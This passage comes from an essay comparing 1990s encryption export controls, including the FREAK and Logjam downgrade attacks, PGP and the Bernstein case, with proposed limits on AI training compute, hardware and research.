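In March 2015, researchers revealed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, could alter the browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade RSA. The server then replied with a 512-bit RSA number, and because of a bug, several major browsers accepted it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the number, which by then took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers kept the same number for long periods,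 so factoring it once could expose many connections. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack, including some US government sites.

A second attack, Logjam, became public that May. It worked in a similar way but targeted Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. It exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself, so browsers without bugs were vulnerable too. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. The attack worked against roughly 8 per cent of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

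Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys. The two attacks came 15 years after the government had abandoned the limits, and they harmed people whose encryption the policy was never meant to weaken. A repealed AI rule could leave similar weaknesses behind if it had required developers to build a particular restriction or access point into their systems. This is less likely with a rule that only banned them from building something.

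### How far the comparison with AI goes

Key length set an upper limit on the strength of a product's encryption, which was what officials needed. A bad password or a faulty cipher could make a 40-bit product weaker than its key length suggested, but nothing could make it stronger. Architecture sets no such limit on an AI model's capability. Transformers range from small programs that sort emails to the most advanced models, and an unfamiliar architecture could do anything a transformer does. Training computation is closer to key length, but it isn't a firm limit either, because algorithms improve.

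Faster computers made the encryption limit unnecessarily strict, since American agencies could have broken longer keys than the law let companies export. This hurt customers and exporters, who lobbied hard for a change. A fixed limit on AI training computation can instead become too loose. The companies that benefited would have little reason to report it, so an AI agency would need its own researchers to notice.

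Encryption was much harder to contain physically. In 1991, the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys well above the export limit, and it soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated him for over a year, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The 1996 rule controlled code on a disk but not the same code in print, so EFF published the design of its DES machine only on paper.

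Training a frontier model still requires thousands of scarce chips, which inspectors can count and locate. The National Research Council noted that governments could control encryption hardware much like traditional weapons, while encryption software crossed borders over a telephone line. As long as AI development needs so much hardware, it will be easier to restrict than encryption was. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, though, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. Training would also be hard to control if Byrnes is right that a gaming card could train a dangerous system.

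Restrictions on AI research would be closer to the encryption case, because they would cover knowledge that fits in a paper or a file. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the code of a new cipher online without a licence. He won in two federal courts, which agreed that the First Amendment protected him. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and after the rules changed the courts set the case aside, according to Diffie and Landau. The free speech question remained unsettled, as in the *Progressive* case.

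The controls limited only exports and never prohibited development. American companies could invent, build and sell encryption of any strength at home, and universities could teach it. Even so, the software industry, civil liberties groups, members of Congress and foreign governments opposed the controls. A ban on developing powerful AI would restrict companies much more, so it would probably create even stronger pressure for exemptions. It would also need to have fewer gaps, since a single developer outside it could defeat its purpose. By contrast, intelligence agencies benefited from the encryption controls as long as most foreigners used weak encryption, even though some used strong ciphers.
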